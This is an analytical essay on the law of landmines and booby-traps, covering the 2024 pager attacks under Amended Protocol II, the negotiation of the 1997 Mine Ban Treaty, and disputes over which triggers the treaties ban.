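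The pagers are harder to classify. If pressing the buttons set them off, they fit the definition of a booby-trap, and Boothby provisionally classed them that way the day after the first explosions. But videos showed some exploding in people's pockets, which suggests a remote signal. Those pagers might count as "other devices", but the definition requires someone to place such devices by hand, which Boothby takes to mean that a person puts each one directly in position. Cohen and Shany found that the drafters had wanted to distinguish these devices from munitions delivered by air, and concluded that the protocol may not cover devices sent by courier.

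Most of the argument has been over the words "specifically designed and constructed" in Article 7(2). Sari argues that, because of these words, the ban does not cover ordinary objects that someone has modified. The definition of a booby-trap includes devices that are "adapted", but Article 7(2) omits that word. The drafters' report described the banned booby-traps as "prefabricated" and suitable for mass production, and Australian, British, Dutch and American manuals follow this reading. When the United States joined the protocol, it also declared that the article does not prevent it from adapting other objects into booby-traps. Sari was replying to Lucas Roorda, whose *Is it Cake?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argued that this reading leaves a gap that conflicts with the protocol's purpose.

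Sari's textual argument is stronger, but it may not help Israel. He accepts that an object can be prefabricated even if its makers use ready-made circuit boards and batteries. If a front company produced the pagers with explosives already in their batteries, the ban would probably cover them even on his interpretation. Sari reaches no conclusion about the pagers because accounts differ on how they were made.

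Cohen and Shany offer Israel a different defence. They suggest that "harmless" objects are those with no military use, whereas Hezbollah bought these pagers for military communications. They found an early draft, from four countries including France and Britain, that exempted military equipment from the ban, but the final text has no such exemption. The drafters did write a military exception into the rule on kitchen utensils, so they could have written one here too. Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, noted in Just Security that the Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives exploding communications headsets from the Second World War as an example of what Article 7(2) prohibits. A headset is as much military equipment as Hezbollah's pagers were. Finucane saw a "strong basis to conclude" that Israel had violated the article, as Giacomo reported in *Israel's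 Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (2024).

On the facts as reported, that is the more persuasive view, although the doubts about the trigger and the delivery remain.

The general rules on targeting apply however lawyers classify the pagers. The attackers could not see who was holding each pager, and each would explode whether a fighter or a child held it. The attack was selective only to the extent that Hezbollah chose who received the pagers. Cohen and Shany assume that most went to military operatives, though some medical staff and the Iranian ambassador apparently had them. If 5 to 10 per cent of the holders were civilians, they argue, the attack would resemble a missile barrage with the same error rate. But a missile usually hits the wrong person because something has gone wrong, while a pager harms a civilian holder by working as intended. World Politics Review's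 *Civilian Casualties Aren't the Only Problem With Israel's Pager Attack* compared the operation to laying landmines in a civilian area.

Lebanon's *Working Paper* (2024), submitted to a meeting of CCW members that November, said the attacks had killed around 40 people and violated Article 7. The protocol has no court or committee that could rule on the complaint. Its members commit only to "consult each other" about disputes over what it means.

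### Why many wanted a ban, and whom the protocol binds

The review of the 1980 protocol, which ended in 1996, extended the rules to civil wars and added the 8-gram rule and a duty to clear mines. Each change addressed a real defect. Williams writes that the protocol put the needs of armies before the lives and limbs of civilians, and that the review brought "no meaningful change". This is too harsh as a description of the text, but Williams is right that the review did not resolve the main question. An army could still lay anti-personnel mines, including long-lived ones, if it promised to guard them.

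The mines then killing people in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan were already in the ground, often unfenced and with no army left to maintain a fence. Design standards for future mines could not help there, and the deferrals let some of the largest armies keep using old stock for years. The Red Cross had already concluded in 1994 that only a worldwide ban would be truly effective. By September 1995, while the review was still under way, 14 governments had declared support for one. Even some states that joined the amended protocol treated it as a stopgap. In its January 1998 declaration, Hungary announced a total ban on producing and transferring anti-personnel mines and called for wide adherence to a treaty banning them.

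In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), lawyer Natalie Nunn calls the 1996 text "unquestionably a humanitarian improvement" but argues that the CCW's consensus rule limited it, because the most reluctant states could block anything stronger. This convincingly explains why the text stopped short of a ban. The same rule may also help explain why those states were willing to join.

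The best argument for the protocol is that it attracted states that do not belong to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. According to UNODA's *Final document* (2025), the protocol had 107 parties in November 2025. Those outside the ban include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea are not parties to the protocol. It is also the only treaty that covers all types of mines together with booby-traps and other devices, so it still matters to states that have given up anti-personnel mines.

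Its weakness is that parties have to give so little proof that they comply. They must pass laws, train their soldiers and punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the rules, but each government polices itself. The United States and Israel declared that they would not accept the jurisdiction of any international tribunal over their citizens for violations. Parties must also report every year, but only 68 of the 107 had filed reports before the 2025 conference. All seven powers named above had filed one, although South Korea marked its report as not available to other parties.

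Delegations at that conference, held in Geneva on 11 November 2025, could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure. They held one plenary meeting, with no general debate. Ireland (2025) had to submit its statement in writing, and asked that the next conference's president consult delegations about whether they could discuss good practice in carrying out the protocol.

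## How was the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated?

When the CCW review ended in May 1996 without a ban on anti-personnel mines, more than 40 governments already wanted one. The CCW operated by consensus, so Canada moved the negotiations outside it and invited governments that wanted a ban. They agreed on a treaty in Oslo in September 1997, over American objections, and opened it for signature that December.

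### The campaign and its evidence

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, including Human Rights Watch, the French group Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Erickson points out in *Changing History?* that all six did humanitarian work in mined countries and none came from the traditional disarmament community. They wanted governments to stop using, making, stockpiling and trading the mines, and to pay for clearance and the care of victims.

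Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont was an early ally of the campaign. He had met a boy in a Central American hospital who would be on crutches for life because of a mine. John English, a former Canadian member of parliament, writes in UNODA's history of the treaty that Leahy went on to sponsor a moratorium on American exports of anti-personnel mines, which President George H. W. Bush signed the month the campaign was founded. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban the mines at home.

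The case for a ban rested on casualty figures. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) collected the main ones. The US State Department estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, and the ICRC thought some 900 of them died. The State Department also estimated that 84 million mines lay uncleared in 64 countries. UN teams lifted about 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and militias laid between 2 and 5 million new ones. Removing a three-dollar mine cost between $200 and $1,000.

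The global totals were rough because nobody can count buried mines, but local surveys were more reliable. One in Zimbabwe found that mines left over from the war of the 1970s had killed at least 66 people since 1980 and maimed an estimated 402, along with some 9,000 cattle. The surveyors thought their figures might be up to 40 per cent too low.

### Did the mines work?

Defence ministries answered that they needed the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, armies use anti-personnel mines to protect their troops from an advancing enemy or to steer the enemy into their fire. Military experts consulted by the ICRC at a meeting in January 1994 agreed unanimously that mines were legitimate and had no viable alternative. Few governments offered evidence, so the ICRC commissioned a study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had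 been the UN's senior adviser on demining.

Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940, using published histories, consultations with officers and his own visits to mined countries. A military historian searched major military libraries for him, but he had no access to classified records. In February 1996, officers from eight countries, including Blagden, discussed the work and unanimously agreed on its conclusions. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed them in a personal capacity.

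Blagden first asked whether armies used the mines as law and military doctrine require, and found that they seldom did. The best exception came from the wars between India and Pakistan, in which disciplined armies fought briefly over valuable farmland, mapped their minefields and cleared them soon afterwards. Elsewhere, the maps were usually missing or wrong, and the fences around the minefields were gone.

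He then looked for a conflict in which anti-personnel mines played a major part in the outcome, and found none. Rhodesia laid a 359-kilometre minefield to keep guerrillas out, but its army stopped watching most of it after a few months, and the guerrillas dug their way through with shovels. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines in Kuwait, but an American division that expected to take 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions did it in two. In Korea, Chinese infantry walked through the UN forces' minefields and regularly dug up the mines for their own use. South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30-kilometre minefield in Namibia in 1988, partly because an enemy could have driven round it in about half an hour.

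The study also proposed replacing minefields with electronic sensors linked to machine guns or similar weapons. Blagden wrote that these would stop infiltrators better, and would cause far fewer indiscriminate casualties if a person confirmed the threat and decided to fire.

Some objections were factual. Blagden had written that none of the foreign armies in Vietnam, including Australia's, kept full records of their minefields. Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, replied that Australian troops had scrupulously recorded and fenced theirs and cleared them before leaving, and the ICRC printed his reply. A larger objection is to the test itself, because hardly any single weapon decides a war, and an officer who lays mines around a camp may want only an hour's warning. Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, a study for Canada's defence department, agreed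 that mines had not won wars and that other weapons could do the same work at least as well. But they also found that mines had slowed movement and affected the pace of operations, and that their psychological effect was hard to measure. In Vietnam, mines and booby-traps caused up to 11 per cent of American combat deaths.

The ICRC had also called for a ban two years before it published the study, so it was not a neutral sponsor, and the officers who endorsed the conclusions were self-selected. The finding on military value is therefore best read as a narrow claim that armies could manage without the mines, at some disadvantage. The finding on how armies used mines is stronger. It did more to undermine the 1996 rules, which depended on maps, fences and guards that even professional armies had rarely maintained.

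### From Ottawa to Oslo

Canada held its conference in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, with 50 states participating and 24 observing. Foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy closed it by inviting every government to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Most delegations had no warning. Maslen and Herby, who followed the process as members of the ICRC's legal division, note in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that only about 50 governments had publicly backed a ban and that many people thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement then possible. The campaign's Jody Williams recalls Axworthy saying that Canada would sign even if only one other country did.

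France and the United States wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, at the Conference on Disarmament, whose members included Russia and China. The Conference too worked by consensus, and it never managed to open negotiations on a ban.

Austria circulated a first draft within weeks and revised it as governments commented. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the text in Vienna in February 1997. In April, 121 met in Bonn to argue about verification, a dispute that ended in a compromise between German and Mexican positions. The changes to the main obligations went in two directions:

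| | First draft, late 1996 | Second draft, March 1997 | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines covered | Those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person | "Primarily" deleted | "Primarily" still absent |
| Destroying stockpiles | 1 year, with 1 more if needed | 3 years | 4 years |
| Clearing mined land | 5 years, with 2 more if needed | 10 years for minefields, no deadline for other mines | 10 years for all mined areas, with renewable extensions of up to 10 years |

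Negotiators tightened the prohibition but loosened the deadlines. Heavily mined countries could not have cleared their land in five years, and they would have stayed out of a treaty that put them in breach from the start.

Austria also removed its first draft's justification for the ban, that the mines were "deemed to be excessively injurious and to have indiscriminate effects", after some governments objected that it made their past use of mines look illegal. The second draft contained only a promise never to use them. The dispute resumed at Oslo, where the United States and Britain tried to keep the preamble from implying that the mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. They failed, and the preamble names the principle of distinction as one basis of the ban. The treaty does not, however, declare that the mines were already unlawful.

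### Three choices that protected the ban

In June, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration that called for a comprehensive ban and forwarded the Austrian draft to Oslo for negotiation. Only states that formally supported the declaration could vote in Oslo, while the rest attended as observers. This kept the strongest opponents from voting, but Japan, Kuwait, Spain and Venezuela took part despite reservations about the text. The United States also joined, on 18 August, having already announced that it wanted exceptions.

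Voting mattered more, since two-thirds of the participants could decide where consensus proved impossible. Leklem explains in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that this threshold applied to any proposed change to the draft. The Austrian text was therefore the default, and anyone who wanted an exception had to find the votes for it. At The Hague in 1907, by contrast, supporters of limits on minelaying had needed an absolute majority, and several of their proposals fell short.

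*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a report from the Oslo conference, lists 90 full participants, including 26 African states. If all 90 had voted, an amendment would have needed 60 votes, so 31 states could have blocked it. The African states, which held out together for a ban without exceptions, needed only five allies to do so. The conference never voted. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, judged where the majority stood on each of at least 57 amendments, and delegates knew how a vote would go. They had adopted the voting rules by consensus on the opening day, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*, so the United States could not complain that others had imposed them.

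The negotiators also included an article forbidding reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty when it joins. Several delegations tried to delete this article or to suspend it during armed conflict. If they had succeeded, a government that failed to win an exception at Oslo could have written its own later. States could still declare how they interpreted the text. Canada, for example, recorded its view that its soldiers could serve in a UN operation alongside an ally that used mines.

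### What the United States asked for

The best-known American demand was an exception for Korea. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), Bill Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers, 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that mines would slow an attack while reinforcements arrived. They lay in marked areas of a demilitarised zone where nobody lived, so he did not consider them part of the humanitarian problem. The American proposal would have exempted support for a United Nations command wherever one had concluded an armistice, without naming Korea.

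Clinton was probably right that those mines harmed few civilians compared with the ones in Angola or Cambodia. Other delegations were more worried that an exception for the United States would lead other countries to seek their own. Venezuela wanted to keep mines for emergencies that threatened its security or territory, and a government that had refused Venezuela could hardly accept the same argument from Washington. Leklem reports that campaigners feared this kind of imitation.

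The second demand was an exemption for anti-personnel mines that protected anti-tank mines. Some American systems scattered the two together to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path by hand. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997) called the smaller mines "anti-handling devices". The draft already allowed such devices if they were attached to an anti-tank mine or placed under it, and the United States asked to add the words "or near". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, this would have exempted three American systems from the ban.

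Clinton thought the refusal unfair, since the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems. He added that the American mines self-destructed, and that in thousands of tests only one had done so late, by an hour. But a device fixed to an anti-tank mine goes off when someone disturbs that mine, while a separate mine nearby can be set off by anyone walking past. Nobody could say how near a separate mine had to be to count as part of an anti-tank system. One negotiator told Velin that relabelling these mines was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The ICRC's experts had also found few historical examples of anti-personnel mines protecting anti-tank mines effectively.

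The United States then dropped its demand for a permanent Korean exception and asked instead to defer parts of the treaty for nine years while the Pentagon developed alternatives. The Spokesman-Review calculated that this deferral, combined with the ten years allowed for clearance, could have delayed full compliance for up to 19 years. The United States had earlier wanted to keep the whole treaty from taking effect until most producers and users of mines had ratified it, which would have let the countries least willing to join decide whether it took effect.

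The American demand for a delay in complying with the treaty came closest to succeeding. Japan also wanted states to be able to defer compliance, and the conference considered a general transition period. Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister, discussed with Clinton by telephone whether the United States might give up its other demands in return for a long deferral. The campaign and the firmest pro-ban governments denounced the idea, which would have weakened the treaty for everyone. Maslen and Herby write that the conference dropped the transition period because the Americans did not think the version on offer would let them join early.

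The last demand was a right to withdraw if attacked. Austria's first draft had offered a similar right, letting a state leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Some governments wanted no right of withdrawal, because states would be most tempted to use it in wartime, when the ban mattered most. Under the final text, withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends.

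On 16 September the United States asked for 24 hours to find support for its Korean and anti-tank exemptions. RFE/RL (1997) reported from Oslo that the chief US delegate, Eric Newsom, announced the next day that he had found none. The conference approved the text that day, and Clinton announced that he would not sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that 89 countries formally adopted the treaty and that South Korean and American commanders in Seoul welcomed Clinton's refusal.

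Whether the refusals were wise depends on what a concession would have achieved. Velin heard from delegates that China and Russia would reject any clear ban, however much the text accommodated the United States. If so, a concession would have weakened the rule for every party in order to gain one, and close observers doubted that even the United States was ready to sign. The refusals left the United States, the world's strongest military power, outside the treaty.

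### Signature and entry into force

In Ottawa, 122 states signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997, and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified it at the signing. The campaign and Williams received the Nobel Peace Prize the following week.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. Some governments had wanted more, because of the security risks of giving up the mines, but the ICRC pointed out that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had needed only two. Burkina Faso was the fortieth state to ratify, and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, after the required six-month wait. Unlike the 1907 convention on sea mines, it binds its parties in every war, whether or not their enemies have joined.

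### Why did it succeed?

Erickson's explanation begins with the end of the Cold War. In the 1970s the superpowers set the arms control agenda, and nuclear weapons dominated it. Sweden and other small states wanted to prohibit some conventional weapons, including anti-personnel mines, but could not win wider support. After 1991 nobody was sure who would lead or what the main threats were, which gave smaller states and campaigners room to act. The contrast between the 1970s and the 1990s supports this explanation, but the evidence of harm also grew between those decades. Much of it emerged only in the 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and once Western aid workers had reached the areas mined during the Vietnam War.

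Governments failed to agree a ban in the CCW in 1995 and 1996 but succeeded at Oslo a year later. A favourable moment cannot explain the change, because the weapon was the same and the Cold War had ended before both negotiations. The campaign was also already strong, and its members brought petitions with 1.7 million signatures to the CCW review in Vienna. The obvious differences at Oslo are that reluctant states no longer had a veto and that the participants were self-selected. This comparison is the best evidence available on the causes of the ban, and it points to procedure as the explanation.

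Campaigners did change governments' positions, which procedure could not do. English reports that campaigners in Australia organised quickly after learning that the foreign ministry opposed a ban, and the government began to shift. The most famous example, the influence of Diana, Princess of Wales, on Britain, is less convincing, because the change of government in spring 1997 better explains Britain's move towards the ban. Diana walked through an Angolan minefield that January and died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and English writes that Britain moved dramatically towards the ban after her death. But the Mail & Guardian noted at the time that Britain had announced its own ban in May, fulfilling a longstanding Labour Party pledge.

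Other scholars stress legitimacy. In Erickson's account, which draws partly on the political scientist Richard Price, campaigners "grafted" the ban onto older rules protecting civilians, which made using the mines look disreputable as well as harmful. Clinton's behaviour fits this account. He refused to sign the treaty but promised to give up the mines everywhere except Korea by 2003. When a reporter asked about keeping company with Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, he insisted that "we're not in their company".

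Low military value would produce much the same restraint, because a government readily gives up a weapon it hardly needs. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for states that believe they need mines. In 1997 most such states stayed away. The Arms Control Association listed India, Pakistan, Israel, Egypt, Syria and both Koreas among the likely non-signatories, and expected nearly three-quarters of the signatories to be countries without a mine problem. Low military value therefore explains much of who joined. It is a weaker explanation for Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, where armies had relied heavily on mines and the damage to civilians is a more likely motive.

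### The same method for cluster munitions

Ten years later, governments repeated the process for cluster munitions. The CCW's members could not agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. States that had endorsed a declaration of shared aims could take part fully in the final conference in Dublin, where the rules again allowed a two-thirds vote. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which also forbids reservations, and 94 signed it that December. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

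This second success suggests that the method did not depend on the unusual conditions of the early 1990s, but the resulting ban was less complete. Erickson argues that militarily strong states put up more resistance to new limits after the attacks of September 2001, and that campaigners had to compromise. In the 2007 declaration, governments had promised to prohibit only cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", so they could argue about which ones did. The final text allows parties to fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, and its definition excludes some munitions whose bomblets use sensors to find individual targets.

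## Where do the treaties draw the line between banned and permitted triggers?

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids reservations, so a government that joins and wants to keep a particular weapon has to argue that it is not an anti-personnel mine. Those arguments depend on a short definition that the negotiators adapted from the 1996 protocol. In general, the treaty bans a munition that goes off because a person is there, whatever its name and however advanced its sensor, but not the same munition if a soldier fires it. The difficult cases are weapons that can work either way and anti-vehicle weapons that a person can also set off.

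### Two definitions, a few words apart

Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a fact sheet on anti-vehicle mines that people might set off by accident, reproduces most of the 1997 wording. That wording differs in four places from the 1996 text published by UNMAS.

| | 1996 protocol | 1997 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | A munition "placed under, on or near the ground" | A munition "designed to be placed" there |
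| Anti-personnel mine | "Primarily designed to be exploded by" a person's presence, proximity or contact | "Designed to be exploded by" the same things |
| Anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device | No mention in the definition | Not an anti-personnel mine merely because it has the device |
| Anti-handling device | Fires when someone tries to "tamper with the mine" | Fires when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine" |

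The word "primarily" caused the most trouble. The ICRC feared that a government could claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other primary purpose. According to Maslen and Herby, governments were about evenly divided over the word in February 1997, but those most active in the negotiations came to support removing it.

How much the deletion of "primarily" changed is less clear. In declarations collected by Verdragenbank, more than a dozen governments, including China and Israel, said when they joined the 1996 protocol that the word meant only that an anti-handling device does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel one. The 1997 treaty states that exemption outright, so on this reading the two definitions cover much the same weapons. Norway argued in *Intervention on art 2* (2003) that the deletion deliberately widened the ban and made a mine's name and main purpose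 irrelevant. Britain, which opposed Norway on other points, agreed that the 1997 definition was broader. Russia and the United States made no declaration about "primarily", so they remain free to rely on the looser wording.

At Oslo, Australia proposed to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The other delegations did not accept this, partly because they believed no such mine existed or was under development. The definition therefore refers to "a person", which includes a soldier, so a mine that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians would still be illegal for the treaty's parties.

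A more advanced sensor does not take a device outside the ban either. The ICRC's *Views and Recommendations on Improvised Explosive Devices* (2019) lists passive infrared sensors, which respond to body heat, alongside pressure plates and tripwires as triggers that bring a device within the ban. It also notes that "contact" means touching, so the ban does not require the victim to move or disturb the mine.

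### Claymores, grenades and home-made mines

The treaty does not cover a Claymore that a soldier fires by command, but it does cover a Claymore or other directional charge that a tripwire sets off. A soldier can turn the permitted weapon into a banned one in a few minutes by changing how it fires. Docherty relies on the exclusion of command-detonated charges to read the ban as a rule about human control.

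The United States labels a tripwired hand grenade a booby-trap. The ICRC argues that a party to the 1997 treaty could not use that label to avoid the treaty's ban, because an explosive booby-trap can also be an anti-personnel mine. It points out that government experts said much the same in 1973.

Improvised devices raised a similar question, since nobody "designs" them in a factory. Several states wanted to be sure that the treaty covered them. Maslen and Herby report that the Oslo negotiators accepted Australia's point that anything improvised or adapted to work as an anti-personnel mine counts as one. The parties have since confirmed at their annual meetings that the definition covers improvised mines as well as manufactured ones. Roadside bombs that someone detonates by radio remain outside it, although the 1996 protocol regulates them as "other devices".

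The ICRC has found improvised mines in the doorways of houses and schools, some with explosives made from household goods such as nail polish. It wants governments to stop calling these weapons "IEDs", because that term also covers home-made rockets and remote-controlled bombs and so obscures governments' duty to report and clear the mines. If the treaty had covered only factory-made mines, it would have missed the larger source of harm. Victim-activated improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people in 2024, compared with 1,540 for factory-made anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025), a summary by a demining charity.

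### An operator between the sensor and the explosion

The US Army's Spider system relies on the difference between victim activation and command detonation. Human Rights Watch's *US Senators Move to Stop Landmine Production* (2006) describes a control unit that can monitor up to 84 hand-placed munitions, which spread a web of tripwires across the area. When someone touches a wire, the operator decides whether and when to fire. In this mode, Spider is command-detonated and falls outside the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

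But the design also had a "battlefield override", which let the victim set off the munition without an operator. JURIST's *US considers new 'networked munitions', rejects treaty banning landmines* (2005) reported that officials insisted this would not be the system's primary use. They also said the munitions would shut themselves off or run out of battery power after 30 days.

That defence fits the 1996 definition, which includes the word "primarily", better than the 1997 one. Human Rights Watch argued that the override made Spider an anti-personnel mine that the Mine Ban Treaty would prohibit, and the treaty's text supports this. The treaty bans stockpiling as well as use, and it defines a mine by its design. A munition built with a switch that lets the victim set it off would therefore be illegal to stockpile, even if nobody ever used the switch. The United States was not a party, so the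 treaty did not prevent it from buying the system. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2006 would have barred the purchase of any weapon designed for victim activation.

The Army was still stressing human control in 2018, when it tested an upgrade to Spider. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepted that human control made Spider different from a landmine, but only if the human stayed involved and soldiers collected the munitions afterwards.

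Even if a system has no override, an operator who cannot see the site has little basis for deciding whether to fire, because a tripwire shows only that something has moved it. Human Rights Watch raised this problem about Matrix, a related system for firing Claymores. The Army's programme manager said that Matrix used electro-optical and infrared sensors and that operators identified targets visually, but the distance at which they would do so remained unknown.

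The 1997 definition sets no standard for what the operator must know. It excludes a charge fired by a soldier watching the target through binoculars, and also one fired by a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The second soldier would probably break the rules on distinction and precautions, but those rules apply to each attack and would not make the weapon itself illegal.

### Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off

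The treaty permits anti-vehicle mines, even those fitted with anti-handling devices. Sauer wrongly writes in *War on the Rocks* that anti-vehicle mines are exempt only if they have no such device. The harder question is how sensitive the device may be.

At Oslo, the United States argued that its mixed systems of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines were safer for civilians than the anti-handling devices the draft permitted. Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not permit devices that an innocent act could set off. The next day, Britain proposed to define an anti-handling device as one that fires when someone tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise disturb" it. Norway asked to insert "intentionally", and Canada, Belgium, Chile and, on behalf of the African states, Zimbabwe supported the change. Sweden preferred the British wording, but Britain accepted Norway's version a day later.

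Because of that one word, a device counts as an anti-handling device, and is covered by the exemption, only if it fires solely when someone deliberately interferes with the mine. If it also fires when a child stumbles against the mine, the exemption no longer applies, and the mine may count as an anti-personnel mine.

This account of the talks comes from Stephen Goose, deputy head of the campaign's delegation, who had a stake in how governments read the treaty. Maslen and Herby, who were in the ICRC's delegation, confirm that a number of states relied on the "innocent act" argument. Goose adds that Australia asked the conference to recognise a consensus that the treaty banned anti-vehicle mines that function as anti-personnel mines, and that nobody objected. However, the lack of objection is weaker evidence than explicit treaty text would be, and some governments later rejected that conclusion.

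The greatest disagreement was over sensitive fuses that serve as the mine's main trigger rather than as a device to protect it. A tilt rod is an upright pole that fires the mine when something pushes it over, and a break wire fires the mine when something snaps the wire. In a paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, Germany advised against using tilt rods, break wires or tripwires to trigger anti-vehicle mines. It reported that a pull of only 1 to 4 kilograms would set off a tripwire, and that engineers could not design tilt rods or break wires that a person would not set off.

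The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) collected the views of the treaty's parties. It listed 22 states as believing that the ban covered such mines, though one of them, Croatia, had only offered to discuss the matter. Another six (Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Japan and Sweden) disagreed or wanted to deal with the subject elsewhere. Most parties had taken no clear position.

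The dispute was about the word "designed". France held that a weapon's design defines it, rather than its effects, so a mine designed for vehicles is an anti-vehicle mine. Britain accepted that a mine was illegal if it was designed even partly for a person to set off. But it refused to read "designed to" as "capable of", because a person might set off almost any munition in rare circumstances. New Zealand answered that this left a loophole, since a state could lay very sensitive mines and say that it had designed them for vehicles. The ICRC pointed out that the treaty would then have the absurd result of forbidding a state to kill a person with a small mine but allowing it to do so with a much larger one.

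The ICRC's 2019 paper offers a more workable test, whether a person would set off the mine through its normal functioning. A tilt-rod mine meets this test because it works as its engineers intended when a walker pushes the rod over. The test excludes the kind of rare case that worried Britain, such as someone setting off a 150-kilogram pressure plate by jumping on it with a heavy load. It answers both Britain's objection and New Zealand's, but mines with thresholds only slightly above a person's weight are still open to argument. Canada and Zambia addressed that problem by setting the minimum threshold at 150 kilograms.

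Governments were closer in practice than their legal arguments suggest. Britain said tilt rods, tripwires and break wires were unacceptable on anti-tank mines. Sweden, which wanted the issue handled in the CCW, ordered its forces in 2001 not to take two types of vehicle mine out of storage without removing the tripwires. Hungary withdrew 400,000 tilt-rod mines from service, and Slovakia began destroying almost 9,000.

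Electronic sensors are harder to judge than visible triggers such as tilt rods, because only someone with the maker's data can tell whether a seismic sensor, for example, will respond to footsteps. The Human Rights Watch fact sheet questioned the legality of dozens of anti-vehicle mines with magnetic, acoustic, seismic or infrared sensors, including the South African Intelligent Horizontal Mine. It could not determine which were lawful, because too little information was available on how strong a signal each needed to fire.

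### How the talks on anti-vehicle mines ended

The ICRC (2001) brought together technical experts to examine individual mines and find ways to make them less likely to harm civilians. Two years later, the ICRC proposed that the parties agree on "best practices" for fuses without settling what the definition meant. It hoped for a result before the treaty's 2004 review conference. But the ICRC's *Statement on Article 2* (2005) still reported "considerable difference" in how the parties interpreted and applied the definition.

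Japan and Sweden preferred the CCW, where Germany had proposed standards for fuses and a group of twelve states had made a separate proposal. The CCW also included major military powers outside the Mine Ban Treaty, so a rule agreed there would have covered more of the major armies. But the CCW needed consensus, and its members did not agree on new rules. A paper for the CCW Meeting of States Parties (2012) said that states had still not adequately addressed the problem. The *MOTAPM Meeting Report* (2016) from the GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, found that years of initiatives had led to no specific international action. The 1996 protocol's weak rules on anti-vehicle mines therefore remained unchanged.

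Britain argued in 2003 that nobody had shown that sensitive fuses caused a significant humanitarian problem. There was good evidence of harm from anti-vehicle mines in general. A paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts described two villages in Mozambique that a single mine had cut off for more than ten years, and the 2012 paper counted some 79 Red Cross and Red Crescent staff killed or injured between 1990 and 2002. Neither example shows how much of the harm was due to the type of fuse. The UN's mine-action agencies gave more direct evidence in 2004, when they reported that deminers could not use dogs at all where anti-vehicle mines had tripwires, break wires or tilt rods.

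Whether the treaties ban anti-vehicle mines with highly sensitive triggers also remains an open legal question. The ICRC's *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025) repeats that some of these mines can work in the same way as anti-personnel mines.

### The exemption for sensor-guided cluster munitions

The states that banned cluster munitions in 2008 treated sensors quite differently. Under the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a cluster munition is a weapon that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) leaves a weapon outside this definition if it meets all of five conditions:

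- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The text says the exemption is meant "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The first three conditions mainly limit the area effects. A weapon that scatters hundreds of bomblets hits everything in a field, while an exempt one can make at most nine separate strikes, each aimed at an object that a sensor has found. The two electronic features address the risk from submunitions that fail to explode.

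None of the conditions requires the sensor to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. A submunition that homed in on any warm vehicle would engage "a single target object" whether it hit a tank or a bus. With such a sensor, as with a mine, the chance of hitting a civilian first would match the civilian share of the traffic. The ordinary rules of targeting still apply, so the gunner would have to keep the weapon away from a road full of civilian vehicles.

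The exemption also depends on design, not results. It sets no maximum failure rate, whereas the 1996 protocol sets percentage limits for self-destructing anti-personnel mines. The definition also doesn't require a state to prove, in tests or in combat, that the sensors find the right objects. The case for exempting these weapons therefore rests on what their makers intended, without public evidence of how often they hit the wrong object or fail to explode.

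### Why the two treaties differ

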